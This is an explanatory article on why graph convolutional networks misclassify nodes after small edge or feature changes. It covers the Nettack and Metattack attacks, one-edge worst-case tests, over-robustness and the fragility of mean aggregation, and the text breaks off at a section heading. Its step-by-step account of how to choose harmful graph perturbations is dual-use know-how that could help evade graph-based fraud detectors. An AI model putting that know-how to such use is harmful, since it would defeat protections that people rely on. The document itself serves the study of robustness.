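# Why graph convolutional networks are vulnerable to small changes in the graph, and whether attention and jumping-knowledge networks share the weakness

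## Graphs, neighbourhood aggregation and kinds of attack

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between pairs of them, called edges. Scientific papers and their citations form a graph, as do blogs and their hyperlinks, or people and their friendships. A graph neural network takes as input data about each node and the edges between nodes. The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), is among the simplest and most widely used. It predicts a node's class by averaging the node's data with that of its neighbours, a step called aggregation.

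Aggregation makes predictions much more accurate, but it also makes the prediction for one node depend on other nodes' data. A few false links or altered features can therefore turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Column networks, graph attention networks and jumping-knowledge networks aggregate by different rules, so whether they share this weakness is a separate question.

### Node classification on a citation graph

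Node classification is the task of predicting the classes of unlabelled nodes in a graph from the nodes' features, the edges and the known labels. For example, a few thousand scientific papers can form a graph in which each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. Each node has a feature vector, which in this example is a row of zeros and ones that records which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. Each paper's class is the one research area it belongs to, but only a few papers are labelled. Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled papers per class and treated citations as undirected, ignoring which of two papers cited the other.

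With so few labels, the words in a paper are not enough to classify it reliably. On the citation graph Cora, Kipf and Welling correctly classified 55.1 per cent of the test papers with a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that uses the features and ignores the edges, and 81.5 per cent with their GCN. On a second graph, Citeseer, the figures were 46.5 and 70.3 per cent.

The citations help because papers mostly cite papers from their own area. This tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class is called homophily. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, measure it with the edge homophily ratio, the share of all edges whose two ends have the same class. The ratio is 0.81 for Cora and 0.74 for Citeseer. Researchers usually count a graph as highly homophilous from about 0.5 upwards, according to *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph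 Neural Networks?* (2021). Even on Cora, though, roughly one edge in five joins papers from different areas, so such an edge is not unusual.

Even without an attack, a GCN can do worse than a model that ignores the graph when homophily is low, because averaging over neighbours helps when they are alike but does harm when they differ. Zhu and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs with different homophily ratios. At a ratio of 0.7, the GCN reached 84.5 per cent accuracy, against 71.7 for a perceptron that did not use the graph. At 0.1, where most neighbours belong to another class, the GCN fell to 37.1 per cent while the perceptron reached 74.9.

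In the usual experiment, the test papers are in the graph during training, and only their labels are missing. Kipf and Welling, for example, trained on the feature vectors and citations of all 2,708 papers in Cora, but on the labels of only 140. This is called transductive learning. In inductive learning, the model has to classify nodes that did not exist during training, which is closer to the situation of a company whose fraud detector has to check new accounts every day. The distinction matters a lot for what an attack on a graph means.

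Three datasets recur in the work on attacks:

- Cora is a citation graph of 2,708 papers with 5,429 links, seven classes and a vocabulary of 1,433 words.
- Citeseer is a sparser citation graph of 3,327 papers with 4,732 links, six classes and 3,703 words.
- PolBlogs is a network of US political blogs from around the 2004 election, with 1,222 blogs and 16,714 links in its largest connected part and two classes, liberal and conservative.

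The name "Cora" refers to more than one dataset. The first study of attacks on GCN-style models, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), used a different version, Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, but labelled the results "Cora". It also kept only the largest connected part of Citeseer, which has 2,110 papers, and gave labels to a fifth of the nodes (half for training, half for deciding when to stop), whereas Kipf and Welling gave labels to 20 per class. Accuracy figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable. All these graphs are also small by present standards. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes the citation networks as too small to tell models apart, since a well-tuned simple model does about as well on them as an elaborate one.

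### The GCN layer

A GCN consists of layers, and each layer computes

H′ = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W )

Each row of the table H is one node's current representation. Before the first layer, the rows are the input features. H′ is the table the layer outputs. A is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself, so that its average includes its own row as well as its neighbours'. The diagonal of D holds each node's degree, which is its number of links, including the one to itself. The two factors D^(−1/2) scale the sums so that nodes with many links do not get huge values. W is a matrix of weights adjusted in training. Each layer has its own W, shared by all nodes. σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

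To compute the new representation of a node i, the layer takes a weighted sum of the node's own row and its neighbours' rows, then applies W and σ. The row of node j has weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two nodes' degrees from D. For a paper with four neighbours, the weight is therefore 0.2 for itself, 0.2 for a neighbour that also has four neighbours, and 0.1 for a neighbour that has nineteen.

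These weights depend only on link counts, not on the neighbours' features or on anything the network learned in training. A node's own data is weighted by the same rule as its neighbours' data. Kipf and Welling list this equal treatment among the limiting assumptions of their model, and suggest a tunable multiplier on I for datasets where the node's own data should count for more.

The formula began as an approximation to a filter that takes more computation. Earlier graph networks filtered the features using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, much as one filters a sound by its frequencies. Kipf and Welling kept only the filter's first-order terms, which involve only immediate neighbours. The result, I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) with D computed from A alone, has eigenvalues as large as 2, so applying it repeatedly can make the numbers grow out of control. Adding the self-links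 before the scaling rather than after it prevents this, and it also raised accuracy on Cora from 79.2 to 81.5 per cent.

One layer mixes a node's features with those of its immediate neighbours. A second layer repeats this with the neighbours' representations, which already include features from their own neighbours. If v is linked to u and u is linked to t, then t's features enter u's representation in the first layer and v's in the second. After two layers, v's representation depends on every node within two steps and on no node further away. With K layers, it depends on nodes up to K steps away.

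Kipf and Welling's standard model has two layers. A softmax function then turns each node's row into a probability for each class, and training adjusts the two weight matrices until the labelled nodes get high probabilities for their correct classes. In their experiments on citation graphs, two or three layers gave the best results. Most of the benefit comes from the first round of averaging. In a comparison in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a GCN reached 70.8 per cent accuracy with one layer and 79.8 with two, while fully connected networks of the same depths, which don't use the edges, reached 53.1 and 55.9.

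### A five-node example

A graph of five nodes, each with a single number as its feature, illustrates the mechanism. The target v has the value 0.1 and is linked to u1, with 0.2, and u2, with 0.3, which have no other links. The remaining nodes, w and x, both have the value −1.4 and are linked only to each other. A node is classified as A if its final value is positive and as B if it is negative. The true class is A for v, u1 and u2, and B for w and x. Every edge therefore joins two nodes of the same class, which makes the graph perfectly homophilous.

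Each layer replaces a node's value with the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. The first layer changes v to (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2. It also changes u1 to (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15 and u2 to (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. The second layer averages these new values, so v ends at (0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.183.

| Node | Links to | Feature | After one layer | After two layers |
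|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | u1, u2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.183 |
| u1 | v | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| u2 | v | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| w | x | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| x | w | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

All five nodes are classified correctly. The two-step reach also shows here, in u1 rather than v, because v has no node two steps away. Although no edge joins u1 and u2, u2's 0.3 contributes to the 0.2 that v holds after the first layer, and u1 takes in that 0.2 in the second.

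The example uses plain averaging instead of GCN's actual weights. With those weights, v would count its own value at 1/3 and each neighbour's at 1/√6, about 0.41, and its value would go to 0.237 and then 0.215. These values differ slightly from those in the example, but the class is the same. The example also leaves out the learned matrix W and the nonlinearity σ. Leaving out σ is less drastic than it may sound, since Zügner and colleagues did the same to get a model simple enough to compute attacks on. Their simplified model was two rounds of neighbourhood averaging followed by a single learned matrix.

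### What an attacker may change, and when

Zügner and colleagues considered two ways a graph might affect how easily a classifier is fooled, which no one had yet tested. Basing each prediction on many nodes might make the classifier harder to fool, since the prediction should survive the corruption of one node. But passing information along edges might also let one manipulated node affect many others. To test this, they defined what an attacker is allowed to do, and most later work uses their terms.

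An attacker can change the graph's edges or its node features. A structural perturbation adds or deletes edges, such as a fake friendship or an irrelevant citation. A feature perturbation changes the input features of one or more nodes, for instance by adding a word to an abstract. An attacker might also falsify the training labels, but that is a different problem. The budget is the number of changes the attacker may make. With word features and undirected edges, adding or deleting an edge counts as one change, and so does switching a word on or off. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts rewiring an edge as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

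Whether an attacker's budget is small depends on where the attacker can make changes. Many experiments allow changes to a percentage of all the edges in the graph and put no limit on any single node. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that this can be far too permissive. On Cora-ML, they put 5 per cent of the edges at 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. (The 798 seems to count each edge in both directions; based on the 7,981 edges that Zügner and colleagues report, it would be 399.) With either number, an attacker could replace all the neighbours of many nodes and stay within the 5 per cent budget. Gosch and colleagues propose adding a limit on the number of changes around each node.

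Attacks also differ in their aim. Some are aimed at one chosen node, the target, while others try to lower accuracy across the whole test set. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) calls these targeted and non-targeted attacks. Targeted attacks can be direct or influencer attacks, a distinction that has no counterpart for a classifier of separate images. A direct attack changes the target's own edges or features, while an influencer attack changes only other nodes and affects the target through the graph. In the five-node example, any edit to v's value or links would be a direct attack on v. Editing u1's value, or linking u1 to some node other than v, would be an influencer attack on v. Zügner and colleagues have in mind a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change how the system classifies another account that he does not control.

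Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes the data before training, and *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) describes its aim as worse performance after training. Poisoning is harder to compute because finding the exact effect of adding an edge would require retraining the model with that edge in place, and there are millions of possible edges. Zügner and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed, simplified model to choose their changes, then training the real model on the altered graph.

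Evasion and poisoning are easy to separate for images, because the training and test images are different files. A transductive experiment has only one graph, which already contains the test nodes. Altering a test node before training also alters the training data, so Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as the more natural attack in this setting. An experimenter can still use one altered graph to measure both, keeping the old weights for evasion and retraining for poisoning.

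Evasion tests can overstate robustness when the test nodes were already in the training graph (the transductive setting), as Gosch and colleagues showed in 2023. A defender could store the clean graph during training, ignore the altered graph at test time, and compute predictions from the stored copy. Accuracy under attack would then equal accuracy without attack, whatever the budget, although the model had not learned to resist attacks. A flexible model can learn to do something similar by itself. Gosch and colleagues trained one on deliberately perturbed versions of Cora, together with labels for the test nodes that had been guessed from the clean graph. Its accuracy hardly changed under severe attack because it had in effect memorised which features went with which guessed label, and could do without the edges. *EvA* (2025), which presents a newer attack, also warns that transductive tests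 give a false sense of robustness. A claim that a model withstands evasion on Cora is therefore worth little until one knows whether the test nodes were in the training graph.

The usual measure of an attack's effect on a node is the classification margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a model gives a paper probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 0.3. A negative margin means that the model misclassifies the node, which can happen even on a clean graph. The margin is more informative than a count of errors because it shows how close a node was to the boundary before the attack and how far past it the attack pushed the node. The five-node example has only two classes and one number per node, so the final value can serve as the margin for a class A node, with its sign reversed for a class B node.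 On the clean graph, the margin is 0.183 for v, in class A, and 1.4 for w, in class B.

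## The evidence that small changes fool a graph convolutional network

Zügner and colleagues had to search millions of possible changes to find the few that harm a GCN's predictions. Their algorithm, Nettack, attacks one node at a time. It takes a graph, a target node, a limit on the number of changes and the set of nodes the attacker can alter, and it returns a changed graph on which a GCN should misclassify the target.

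### How Nettack picks its changes

To avoid retraining the GCN for every possible change, Nettack chooses its changes on the simplified model described earlier, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity σ. Researchers call such a stand-in for the real model a surrogate model. The formulas use  Â, the scaled adjacency matrix D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2), and X, the table of input features. An ordinary two-layer GCN computes softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂). Without σ, the two weight matrices multiply into a single matrix W, and the surrogate computes

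softmax( Â² X W )

The product XW gives every node a score for each class, based on that node's features alone. After two rounds of averaging, the prediction for the target node v is a weighted sum of the scores of the nodes within two steps of v, with the weights given by v's row of Â². An attacker can change the weights by altering edges, or the scores by altering features.

Nettack tries to make v's classification margin on the surrogate as low as possible. It works with the raw scores in Â²XW, because softmax does not affect the difference between two classes' log-probabilities. The procedure is:

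1. Train the surrogate once on the clean graph, which fixes W.
2. List every edge change and every feature change that the attacker is allowed to make.
3. Compute the target's margin after each of these changes, and make the change that lowers it most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the altered graph until the budget runs out.
5. Train the real GCN on the result.

This search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available change at each step and never undoes one. It can miss changes that only work together, so a better search might do more damage with the same budget.

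Step 3 has to be fast, and the linear surrogate makes it so. XW does not depend on the edges, so an edge change affects the target only through one row of Â², and that row is zero for all nodes more than two steps away. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of the row in constant time. Feature changes are simpler still. Switching on word i in node u changes the lead of a wrong class c over the correct class by

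[Â²]ᵥᵤ × (W for word i and class c − W for word i and the correct class)

This is u's weight in v's prediction multiplied by how much more the word favours the wrong class than the right one.

In the five-node example, an attacker who can edit only v's edges has four possible first moves. Deleting the link to u1 raises v's final value from 0.183 to 0.2, further from class B. Deleting the link to u2 lowers it to 0.15. If the attacker links v to w, the first layer gives v the value (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 1.4) / 4 = −0.2 and w the value (−1.4 − 1.4 + 0.1) / 3 = −0.9. The second layer then averages −0.2, 0.15, 0.2 and −0.9, and v ends at about −0.188. A link to x has the same effect. A greedy attacker would add one of these two links, and that single change moves v from class A to class B.

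### Keeping the changes inconspicuous

Someone attacking an image classifier can change each pixel too slightly for people to notice. An edge can only be added or removed, and a graph with thousands of nodes is too large to check by eye. Zügner and colleagues therefore restrict Nettack to changes that pass two tests.

One test concerns the degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, with a lot of sparsely linked nodes and a few very well-connected ones. The test fits one power law to the degrees before the attack, one to those after it, and one to both sets together. If the two separate curves fit hardly any better than the shared one, the change passes. The threshold is very strict: two independent samples from the same power law would fail the test 95 per cent of the time. (The likelihood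 formula printed in 2018 had a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, an error that Zügner and colleagues had corrected in the paper and the code by December 2021.)

The other test limits which words the attacker may add to a paper. Any word may be deleted, but a word may be added only if it often occurs together with words already there. The test starts from a random word of the paper and moves to a random word that co-occurs with it somewhere in the dataset. The new word passes if the chance of landing on it is more than half of the highest value possible. Without this test, the words that Nettack changed most often included "david" in papers on neural networks and "chemical" in papers on probabilistic models, although neither word had ever occurred in its class. With the test, the most frequent changes in neural-network papers involved words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian". The attack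 still succeeded on the surrogate when both tests were applied.

### What Nettack did to GCN

For each of five random splits of the labels, Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets among the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly. Ten had the largest margins, ten had the smallest, and the other 20 were drawn at random. Because well-connected nodes are harder to attack, they set the budget to the target's degree plus 2, which allowed five changes for a paper with three links. They retrained the GCN on the altered graph after each attack, so the results are for poisoning, and they averaged the results over ten training runs.

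They compared Nettack with two other direct attacks. One links the target to random nodes of other classes. The other, the fast gradient sign method, comes from work on images and chooses changes using the gradient, which describes the effect of an infinitesimal change. They also ran Nettack as an influencer attack, in which the attacker controlled five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood but not the target. The table gives the share of targets that GCN classified correctly. "Cora" is again the Cora-ML version.

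| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Random edges to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The direct attack made the GCN misclassify almost every target, including those with the largest margins. It was also extremely successful as an evasion attack, in which the GCN's weights stay fixed. The surrogate was evidently close enough to the GCN that changes computed on the surrogate also worked on the GCN.

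On Cora, the random attack left 61 per cent of the targets correctly classified, even though every new edge led to a node of another class. So a GCN can often classify a node correctly despite several wrong links, and it takes carefully chosen ones to defeat it. On PolBlogs, however, random edges did more harm than the gradient method. This is probably because its blogs have about 27 links on average, which allows some 29 changes, and because with only two classes every wrong link favours the same wrong answer. The gradient method was weak because an edge can only be added or removed whole. Zügner and colleagues found that the gradient often misjudged the effect of such a change, sometimes even whether it would help or hinder the attack.

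A node with many links gained little protection from them. The next table breaks down the share of correctly classified targets by degree.

| Target's degree | No attack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11 to 20 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 21 to 100 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| Over 100 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

However, the attacker's budget grows with the node's degree. For a node with 100 links, the attacker can make 102 changes, which few people would call a small perturbation. The table shows that extra links do not protect a node when the budget rises with them, but it doesn't show that changing a few links can change the network's prediction for a well-connected node.

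Zügner and colleagues compared edge changes with feature changes on the surrogate, using Cora. Edge changes lowered the margin more than feature changes did. Allowing both lowered it most, and about three changes were then enough, on average, to cause a misclassification. This comparison doesn't involve a retrained GCN, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. It also counts one word as equal to one edge, although an edge brings in all of a neighbour's features and some from the neighbour's own neighbours, while a word is one entry among 2,879.

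An attacker did not need to see the whole graph either. In another experiment on Cora, Nettack had access only to the part of the graph nearest the target, and trained its surrogate on that part alone. Direct attacks still did considerable damage when this part was 10 per cent of the graph, while influencer attacks needed about 75 per cent.

### Trying every single edge

Nettack's budget makes it hard to tell how small a harmful change can be. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, addressed this by allowing only one edge change. They trained a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and kept its weights fixed. For every node, they then tried each possible change to a single edge at that node and recorded whether any changed the node's predicted class. They used no surrogate or greedy search, so the result is the exact worst case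 for one direct edge change.

| Allowed change | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Add one edge | 79.57% | 84.66% |
| Delete one edge | 14.26% | 13.77% |
| Either | 79.57% | 84.66% |

Each percentage is the share of all nodes whose prediction changed. Allowing deletions as well as additions did not raise the figure, so an addition could also flip any node that a deletion could flip. The same asymmetry appears in the five-node example, where neither deletion flips v but one added edge does. A deletion can only remove one of v's existing neighbours, whereas an addition can connect v to any other node in the graph.

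Many of the flipped nodes looked secure beforehand. Chen and colleagues measured each node's purity, the percentage of nodes within two steps that share its class. On Cora, one added edge flipped even a node with twelve links and a purity of 100 per cent.

The 79.57 per cent is the share of nodes for which at least one harmful new edge exists. For each node, the attacker could choose among about 2,480 possible new edges on Cora (here the largest connected part of the original, with 2,485 papers, rather than Cora-ML), and only one had to succeed. A random edge would flip far fewer nodes. The figure also counts any change of predicted class, so it includes nodes that the GCN had already misclassified. Chen and colleagues did not require the new edge to pass a test of how noticeable it was, although one extra edge among 5,069 would hardly change the degree distribution.

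The weights are fixed, so this is an evasion test on nodes that were in the training graph. Such tests can overstate a model's robustness if it has memorised the clean data, but that bias is no reason to doubt a finding that the model is fragile.

### Attacking the whole graph through training

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, by Zügner and Günnemann, introduced Metattack, which lowers accuracy across the whole graph instead of targeting one node. Metattack is a poisoning attack, and unlike Nettack, it accounts for the change in weights when the defender trains on the altered graph.

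Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of the form

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the training loss

The training loss depends on the adjacency matrix A, so each training step and the final weights depend on it too. Zügner and Günnemann apply the chain rule backwards through 100 training steps to compute the meta-gradient, which is how the loss after training would respond to a small change in each entry of A. Researchers normally use meta-gradients to improve training settings such as the step size, but Zügner and Günnemann treat the graph as the setting and aim to make the result worse.

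Metattack uses the meta-gradient to score each pair of nodes. It reverses the sign of the score for pairs that already have an edge, because the only change it can make there is to delete the edge. It then makes the highest-scoring change that passes the degree test and leaves every node with at least one edge. After each change, it retrains its surrogate, the same linear model that Nettack uses, and recomputes all the scores.

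The attacker also needs a loss to maximise, but does not have the labels of the test nodes. In the most effective version of the attack, the attacker trains a model on the labelled nodes, uses its predictions as labels for the other nodes, and maximises the loss on those nodes. The next table gives GCN's error rate (%) on the unlabelled nodes under this version. Ten per cent of the nodes had labels, and the figures are averages over five splits with ten training runs each.

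| Edges changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 17.0 | 29.2 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 34.5 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

On the two citation graphs, changing 1 per cent of the edges made no clear difference. At 5 per cent, the error rate rose by about half on Cora-ML and more than tripled on PolBlogs. These increases are much smaller than those from Nettack, but Metattack spreads its changes over many nodes. Five per cent of Cora-ML's edges is 399 changes, about one for every seven papers. On Citeseer, changing 5 per cent made GCN less accurate than a logistic regression that ignores the edges, so the attack cancelled the benefit of using the graph.

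Random changes again did much less damage. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with a method that uses the true class of every node to randomly delete edges within classes and add edges between them. With 5 per cent of the edges changed, the random method raised the error rate on Cora-ML only from 16.6 to 18.0 per cent. Metattack made similar changes. About 81 per cent were additions, and most of these joined nodes of different classes. So joining different classes cannot by itself explain the damage Metattack does. Zügner and Günnemann found that the added edges differed only slightly from ordinary ones in how far apart their endpoints had been, how central the edges were and how many links their endpoints had. They did not establish what makes the chosen edges so harmful.

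Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to change 25 per cent of Cora-ML's edges, then tested the weights learned from each graph on the edges of the other. Weights from the clean graph gave 85 per cent accuracy on the clean edges and 83 per cent on the altered ones, while weights from the altered graph gave only 52 per cent on the clean edges. The altered edges had therefore done their damage mostly by leading the GCN to learn bad weights. This is evidence that training a GCN is fragile, but it provides little evidence about whether averaging over neighbours is fragile once the weights are fixed. It also does not show that a trained GCN can withstand an attack on a quarter of its edges, because these edges were not chosen to mislead fixed weights.

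Allowing feature changes as well as edge changes did not make Metattack stronger. On Citeseer, with 10 per cent changes, the error rate was 37.2 per cent with both kinds of change and 38.6 per cent with edge changes only, a difference within the margin of error. Zügner and Günnemann attribute the lack of improvement to counting a changed word and a changed edge equally toward the limit on changes. The result fits Nettack's finding that changing edges does more damage than changing features, but not its finding that changing both does the most.

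The attacker's knowledge mattered more here than for direct Nettack attacks. Zügner and Günnemann computed the changes on a subgraph with 30 per cent of the nodes, then applied them to the full graph. GCN's error rate rose from 16.6 to 21.2 per cent on Cora-ML but stayed almost the same on Citeseer, at 28.7 per cent.

Metattack's memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limited it to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. Most of the early evidence comes from graphs with fewer than 5,000 nodes (*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, 2026).

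### Whether the true class changes too

An attack on an image classifier counts as a success when the picture still obviously shows a cat but the classifier no longer recognises one. Nobody can confirm by looking at a graph that a node still belongs to its old class, and Nettack's budget allows enough changes to make this doubtful. In the five-node example, v has degree 2, so the budget is four changes. An attacker could delete v's links to u1 and u2 and add links to w and x, which would leave v with only class B neighbours. If linked nodes tend to share a class, a classifier that predicted B for v would be using the evidence properly.

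The test on the degree distribution does not prevent this. An attacker could delete the edges v–u1 and w–x and add v–w and u1–x. Every node would keep the same number of edges, so the degree distribution would not change, but two edges within classes would be replaced by two between classes. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker could repeat such swaps until most edges in a homophilous graph joined different classes. *AHSG* (2024), which presents an attack designed to preserve a graph's main content, also concludes that neither a budget nor limits on such graph properties can guarantee that this content survives.

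To measure how often the class changes, Gosch and colleagues used artificial graphs for which they knew the exact probabilities. They generated the graphs with a contextual stochastic block model, which assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and gives it features that are random numbers around the average for its class. The model links two nodes with probability p if they are in the same class and with a lower probability q if they are not. For graphs of 1,000 nodes, they set p to 0.63 per cent and q to 0.15 per cent, to match the average numbers of links within and between classes on Cora. A node then has, on average, about three neighbours in its own class and fewer than one in the other.

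Another setting, K, controls how informative the features are by setting the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations. At K = 0.5, the best possible classifier is right 59.0 per cent of the time if it uses only the features, and 90.3 per cent if it also uses the edges. At K = 5, the features alone give 99.3 per cent, and the edges add almost nothing.

Because Gosch and colleagues knew these probabilities, they could compute the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable class for a node given its features, its edges and the labels of the other nodes. No classifier can be more accurate on average. They treated a node's class as changed when the Bayes classifier's prediction changed.

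A few new links can change that answer. A link to a node in class B is p/q = 4.2 times as likely if the target is in B as if it is in A. Each link to a B node therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 4.2, and each link to an A node does the same for A, so three new links to B nodes cancel out three old links to A nodes. At K = 1, the target's own features usually shift the odds less than one link does.

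For each setting, Gosch and colleagues added 1,000 new nodes, one at a time, to each of ten graphs, and linked every new node to nodes of the other class. The table gives the percentage of new nodes whose most probable class changed.

| New links to the other class | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
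| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| Degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

With Nettack's budget of degree plus 2, the most probable class could change for nearly every node at K = 1 and for half of them at K = 3. Nettack always uses its full budget, even after the target has been misclassified. The fall from 0.90 to 0.01 on Cora therefore cannot all be counted as GCN error, because the attack may have left some targets with neighbourhoods that made another class more probable.

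The same objection applies to a limit on the total number of changes, such as Metattack's, because it doesn't cap the changes to any single node. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch and colleagues found that omitting this cap also causes a practical problem. When they trained a flexible graph network to resist attacks with no per-node cap, it learned to ignore the edges almost completely.

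### Fragile and too stable at once

If an attack changes the true class, a classifier that keeps its old prediction is wrong. Gosch and colleagues compare the tested model with the Bayes classifier, starting from a clean graph on which the two agree. They call it over-robustness when the attack changes the Bayes classifier's prediction but not the model's. An adversarial example, in their strict sense, changes the model's prediction but not the Bayes classifier's.

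GCN and all the other graph networks tested were over-robust wherever the edges mattered, meaning that they kept the same prediction after edge changes had altered a node's true class. Robustness was measured as the number of edge changes that left a prediction unchanged, relative to the node's degree. For GCN at K = 0.5, with a budget of edge changes equal to the node's degree, the share of this robustness that lay beyond the change in true class was 30.3 per cent under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4 per cent under Nettack.

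The weak attack links the target to nodes of the other class whose features resemble its own. The Bayes classifier uses the labels of the new neighbours, so every link to class B affects it equally. A GCN uses only their features when it makes a prediction. New neighbours from class B barely affect that prediction if their features resemble those of class A, but a neighbour with very different features can change it a lot. The same model can therefore be too stable under some changes and too fragile under others. When Gosch and colleagues combined the GCN's predictions with the known labels of nearby nodes, over-robustness at K = 0.5 fell from 30.3 to 20.9 per cent, without loss of accuracy.

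Something similar seems to happen on real graphs, where no Bayes classifier is available for comparison. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues applied a version of the weak attack to nodes that had not been in the training graph. Among nodes with only one link, half of GCN's predictions stayed the same after more than ten changes. This result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that one edge can flip the predictions for most nodes on Cora, because they searched for the most harmful edge, whereas the weak attack picks edges that should do little harm.

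The usual experiments can still rank models correctly despite over-robustness. When the attack was strong, Gosch and colleagues got the same ranking whether or not they corrected for changes in the true class, but when it was weak, the correction could alter the ranking considerably. They also proved that, when classifying a newly added node, a Bayes classifier is neither over-robust nor vulnerable to small changes, so a model need not give up accuracy to be robust. The proof doesn't show that a GCN can represent such a classifier.

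### How far the one-edge result answers the objection

"True class" has more than one meaning in this dispute. A paper's research area depends on its contents, so a false citation does not change it, and a fraudster who buys links to honest accounts is still a fraudster. In this sense an edge attack never alters the true class, and every misclassification is an error with real consequences. Gosch and colleagues' measure instead uses the most probable class given the altered data. By that standard, a classifier is not at fault if the evidence has changed so much that even the best possible method would be misled. The objection therefore weakens the inference from Nettack's success to a specific defect in GCN, but not the claim that Nettack works.

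The one-edge test is better evidence for that inference. On the artificial graphs, adding one edge changed the most probable class for 9.1 per cent of nodes at K = 1, and for 14.3 per cent at K = 0.1, where the features are almost useless. One added edge could change GCN's prediction for about 80 per cent of nodes on Cora and about 85 per cent on Citeseer. The artificial graphs have a similar average number of links to Cora, so changes in the true class probably explain only a small part of those changed predictions.

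The comparison is rough, because the artificial graphs have two classes while Cora has seven, and their features are simpler than word lists. The objection is also still partly valid for nodes with very few links. If a paper has a single citation link, one added edge makes up half of its neighbourhood, and its class may then be truly uncertain. But the objection does not explain the case of the paper with twelve links, all to papers in its own class.

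The five-node example shows the same pattern. After the attacker links v to w, v still has two neighbours in class A and only one in class B, and its own value is still positive. A count of neighbours would keep v in class A, but the average puts it in class B because w's −1.4 outweighs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 combined.

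## Why averaging over neighbours is fragile

A single value can shift an average by any amount if it is extreme enough. Chen and colleagues attribute GCN's weakness to this property. Their argument draws on robust statistics, in which researchers have studied since the 1960s how much a few bad data points can distort an estimate.

### The same attack on a mean and a median

In the five-node example, linking v to w lowers v's first-layer average from 0.2 to −0.2. Deleting links can't make the average negative. It stays at 0.2 without u1, falls to 0.15 without u2, and falls to v's own value of 0.1 without either.

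The layer could instead take the median, which is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values when the number of values is even. After the link to w is added, v's inputs are −1.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the median is 0.15 and v stays in class A. The table shows what happens as the attacker adds more links. Its last row assumes that the attacker can find a third node with the value −1.4, although the example has only two.

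| Links added to nodes with −1.4 | Mean at v | Median at v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.44 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.65 |

The mean changes sign at the first link and the median at the third. After the third link, the median is slightly further off than the mean. A median barely moves while the bad inputs are a minority, but it shifts abruptly once they no longer are.

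### The breakdown point

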